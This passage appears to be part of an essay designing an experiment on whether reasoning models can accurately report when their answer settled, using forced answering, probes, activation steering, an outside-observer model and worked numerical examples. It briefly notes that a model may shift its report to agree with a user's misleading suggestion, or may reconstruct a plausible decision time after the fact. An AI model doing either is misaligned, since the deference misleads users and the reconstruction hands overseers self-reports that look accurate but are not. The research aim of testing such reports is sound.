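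Several matching answers in a row aren't enough to show that a model has decided, either. On one mathematics problem, a small DeepSeek model gave the wrong answer, 37, to ten consecutive requests before its reasoning reached the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues found that in 736 of 1,500 traces, the forced answers matched for a while, but the model later abandoned that answer.

The test can avoid this mistake because the researchers have the whole trace before they score anything. They could define the commitment point as the first step after which the final answer keeps at least 90% probability under both wordings until the end of the trace. The high threshold matters in the parcel puzzle because, with only B and C left, a model forced to guess would often answer B before it had the decisive clue.

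The second measure is a probe trained on the answers the model eventually gave. This would be more independent than the probe Scalena and colleagues built, which they trained on labels from forced answering, so it would inherit any errors in those labels. Their probe also picked out the exact commitment sentence in only 4% to 27% of traces, depending on the model, even on the kind of problem it was trained on. The researchers would also need a probe for the next option the model is about to name, as Han and colleagues used, to check that they aren't mistaking an upcoming word for a decision.

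### Reports during the reasoning and afterwards

The test collects timing reports in two ways, each with its own group of traces. In the marker group, the instructions tell the model to write "SETTLED" at the end of the step where its answer settles. In the question group, the model gets no warning. After it answers, the researchers ask, "After which numbered step did your answer stop changing?" The model can also reply "before step 1" or "there was no such step", so the question doesn't force it to accept a false premise. The researchers ask when the answer stopped changing, instead of when the model decided, to keep the question close to what they measured.

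*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) makes a similar comparison for uncertainty, between models trained to mark a risky step during their reasoning and models trained to state their confidence after the final answer. The marker shows a problem while there is still time to intervene, and the confidence statement summarizes how reliable the completed answer is.

A model that writes "SETTLED" at step four can't be sure it won't change its mind at step nine, so its marker is partly a prediction. If it changes its mind, it may write a second marker. The researchers could treat the last marker as the model's report and count any earlier ones as false alarms.

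A model questioned afterwards can use the whole trace, including the final answer. This gives it more evidence, but also makes it easier for the model to reconstruct a plausible decision time from the text. One check, from the design in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, is to ask a delayed question with the task and the model's output removed from the context. In the parcel test, a model questioned this way could only guess a typical step. If its reports were just as accurate as before, they probably didn't depend on the trace.

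### Calibration and the outside observer

Before relying on the model's reports about its decisions, the researchers inject a concept at a numbered step and check whether the model can name that step, with sham trials mixed in. This only tests whether the model can match an internal event to a step number, so they shouldn't use its average error to correct the reports of decisions, the way Libet used his subjects' average error in timing skin pulses.

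The outside observer is a different model of similar ability. The researchers give it the clues, the numbered steps and the final answer, then ask it the same question about when the answer stopped changing. If they give the first model examples or training, they need to give the observer the same.

### A worked example

Suppose the researchers test two models, X and Y, with the question asked afterwards. For simplicity, both have the same average commitment points.

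| | Decisive clue at step 4 | Decisive clue at step 9 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured commitment point | 4.3 | 9.2 | |
| Model X's report | 7.8 | 8.6 | 0.16 |
| Model Y's report | 5.3 | 10.1 | 0.98 |

The averages for the commitment point are slightly later than the decisive clue because the answer sometimes takes another step to settle. The slope shows how far the reports move when the commitment point moves:

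slope = (later average report − earlier average report) / (later commitment point − earlier commitment point)

For Model X, this is (8.6 − 7.8) / (9.2 − 4.3) = 0.8 / 4.9 = 0.16. Its reports barely change when its answer settles much later. It may rely on a general theory that decisions come about two-thirds of the way through. But on the puzzles with a late decisive clue, its average report is only 0.6 steps too early, while Model Y's is 0.9 steps too late. A researcher who used only those puzzles might wrongly conclude that Model X is better at reporting when it decided.

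Model X's slope isn't zero, and its averages have more than one explanation. The model might shift every report slightly in the right direction, or it might be exactly right on about one trace in six and name step eight or nine on the others. The researchers would have to look at the individual reports to tell which.

Model Y's slope is 4.8 / 4.9 = 0.98, so its reports move almost as much as the commitment point does. They are also late by 1.0 and 0.9 steps. Subtracting the average delay of 0.95 steps from the reports gives 4.35 and 9.15, both very close to the measured commitment points. A stricter rule for when an answer counts as settled could move both commitment points one step later, which would almost remove the bias but leave the slope the same.

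These averages don't show how precise Model Y's reports are, so the researchers would need to measure the reports' spread around the corrected value before using them on individual traces.

Now suppose the outside observer's averages are 5.2 and 10.0, which also give a slope of 0.98. Model Y's reports would still be useful, but they wouldn't show that it had inside access to its decision. The decisive clue is in the text, and the model might usually write "so it must be B" one step later. Anyone who read the trace could name that step, so the result can't show whether Model Y relied on the trace or used its internal state.

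The researchers could separate the two by using ordinary questions where the answer settles long before the text states it. Lorup's results suggest there would be many. If Model Y were still only about one step late on these traces while the observer was much later, Model Y would have information that this observer missed, though a better reader might still find it in the text.

### Changing the decision, the reasoning and the later evidence

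Model Y's reports might also depend on something that usually happens near the decision, such as the arrival of the decisive clue. A similar problem affects models' stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stick to an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. To find out what a timing report depends on, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

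**This test moves the commitment point without changing the text.** The researchers take a finished trace in which the answer settled at step nine. They run the model over the same text again, but steer it towards B at step four, strongly enough that its forced answers now settle at step five. Then they stop steering and ask for a report. Since Model Y is usually about one step late, its report should move from about step ten to about step six. An unsteered copy of Model Y is an ideal outside observer because it has the same abilities and reads the same text, but it should still report about step ten.

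Some models can locate a disturbance in their activations even if it has nothing to do with a decision, so the steered model might report an early step only because something unusual happened there. The researchers therefore also need to steer in the other direction. On a puzzle with the decisive clue at step four, they could push the model away from B at that step, so that its answer doesn't settle until step seven. A model that detects only the disturbance should still name a step near four, whereas a sound report should move to about eight. As a further control, the report should stay the same after a push of similar size that doesn't change the commitment point.

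Nobody has shown that steering can move the commitment point in this way while the text stays fixed. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They found sentences where three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer, and steered only the last token of each sentence, using a direction derived from the models' stated confidence. Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that a word such as "wait" or "but" would come next by 36 to 42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points.

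But the models rarely changed their answers anyway. Between 84% and 89% of their traces contained only one distinct answer, which they proposed about five to nine times on average. So the steering affected whether a model kept checking, but not necessarily when it settled on an answer. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering while the models wrote, the remaining reasoning became 1,323 tokens shorter or 2,511 tokens longer on average, depending on the direction. The test therefore has to reuse the old text, because if the model writes new text under steering, an observer may be able to read the new decision time from it.

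**Researchers can corrupt the reasoning before and after the reported step.** This test is more useful on ordinary questions with calculations than on the parcel puzzles, where the experimenter already knows which clue matters. Suppose a model says its answer stopped changing after step eight. In one copy of the trace, the researchers alter some numbers in steps seven and eight. In another, they alter equally many in steps nine and ten. They leave the rest of the text alone in both copies and force the model to answer at the end.

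If the model's report is accurate, corrupting a step before the reported one should change the answer much more often than corrupting a step after it. If the answer was settled at step four, altering steps seven and eight should have little effect. If it was still undecided after step eight, altering steps nine and ten should often change it. The researchers need to alter steps close to the reported one. Otherwise, a model that always named the last step would pass easily, because there would be no later step that could change its answer, and altering some earlier step almost certainly would.

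Scalena and colleagues put the dividing line at the measured commitment point, whereas this test puts it at the step the model reports. The test can catch large errors in the model's report but can't show exactly when the model decided, because a model may copy an early mistake into later steps or correct it.

**After the model answers, the user makes a misleading suggestion about when it decided.** In one copy of the conversation, the user says, "It looks as though your answer was settled by step two." In another, the user says "step eleven". Neither remark can affect an answer that is already complete, so a sound report of when it was settled should not change with the suggestion.

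The researchers can express the effect as a share of the distance between the two suggestions. If the suggestions were nine steps apart and Model Y reported 4.6 after the early one and 7.3 after the late one, its report would have moved 2.7 steps, or 30% of the distance. This would resemble the effect of the delayed beep, which changed when people said they had decided to move. But models also tend to agree with users, so Model Y might have changed its report to defer to the user, not because it lacked information. A report that didn't change wouldn't prove inside access either, because a model could base its answer on what it had read in the trace.

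The combined test covers three of the four criteria for introspection that Zou and colleagues use. The slope measures accuracy. Steering the model while keeping the text fixed tests whether the report depends on the internal state and whether that influence stays inside the model. None of the interventions can show that the model meets the fourth criterion, which requires it to represent its own state instead of translating it directly into words.

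### Possible results

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Slope near 0 | The reports say little about when this answer settled, even if their average is about right |
| Slope near 1, with a steady lag, and the observer does equally well | The reports are useful after correction, but inside access is unproved |
| The model beats the observer when the text announces the answer late | The model probably uses information that the observer couldn't get from the text |
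| Reports follow the steered commitment point, but not a push that leaves it unchanged | The reports depend on an internal state connected with the decision |
| The model locates injections but not its own decisions | It can match an internal event to a step, so its difficulty lies elsewhere |
| The model locates neither | It may lack access to the events or be unable to turn that access into a step number |
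| Reports move towards the later suggestion | The model reconstructs the time afterwards, or defers to the user |
| Markers are accurate but later answers aren't | The model may fail to recover the information later, or writing the marker may have helped settle the answer |

### Objections

The two measures may disagree about the commitment point. If the probe always puts it two steps later than forced answering does, the slope stays the same and only the bias changes. An uneven disagreement is more serious because it changes the slope. For example, if forced answering gives averages of 4.3 and 9.2 but the probe gives 7.0 and 9.2, Model Y's slope by the probe's measure would be 4.8 / 2.2, or about 2.2, and its reports would no longer look accurate. The researchers could keep only the traces on which both measures agree, but those would probably have unusually sharp decisions. It would be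 better to publish both results and leave the model's accuracy unresolved.

Better measurement can't settle some disagreements, because "decided" has more than one reasonable meaning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) forced the model to answer 100 times after each sentence of a trace and found that calculations changed the distribution of answers most. But an earlier sentence, such as one choosing a method, may already have determined what the calculation would be. A model that says it decided when it chose a method may be right about what determined its answer but wrong about when that answer became available.

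The marker instruction may also change the reasoning. In *The Self-Report Inversion*, the misleading figure clearly shifted the typical estimate in eight of 60 cases. When the prompt also asked for a list of possible influences, the count fell to five if the list came before the estimate and four if it came after. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but the instruction alone may have made the models more careful. In the parcel test, researchers can check for such an effect by comparing the commitment points of the marker and question groups. If the marker group settles at 5.5 on average instead of 4.3, its markers might still be accurate, but they would describe reasoning that the instruction had altered.

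A model might do badly at first only because it has never had to connect its internal state to a step number. Training on measured commitment points could teach it to do so, but could also just teach it the right format or a rule such as "name the step after the last useful clue". Better scores on new parcel puzzles wouldn't distinguish these possibilities. The researchers should therefore train a copy of the model on shuffled labels, which would teach it the format but not the correct steps, and train the outside observer on the correct labels. They should then test all three on other kinds of questions. The most informative test is steering the model while keeping the text fixed, because a rule about the visible words can't predict a change that leaves those words the same.

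Outsiders can run only part of the test on closed models, because they can't read or alter those models' activations. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of injection experiments and calls the results "fairly messy". Shiller notes that nobody outside the leading companies can directly test the most plausible candidates for introspection, and argues that researchers with access should have to show that those models differ from open ones.

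The parcel puzzle still allows a useful partial test. After each clue, a researcher can open a separate copy of the conversation and ask for an immediate answer, which gives a commitment point without access to hidden reasoning. The outside observer can read the visible conversation, and the researcher can add the misleading suggestion in one more message. But the model may reason privately before each reply, in text the observer can't see. If the model then did better than the observer, that extra text might be the only reason.
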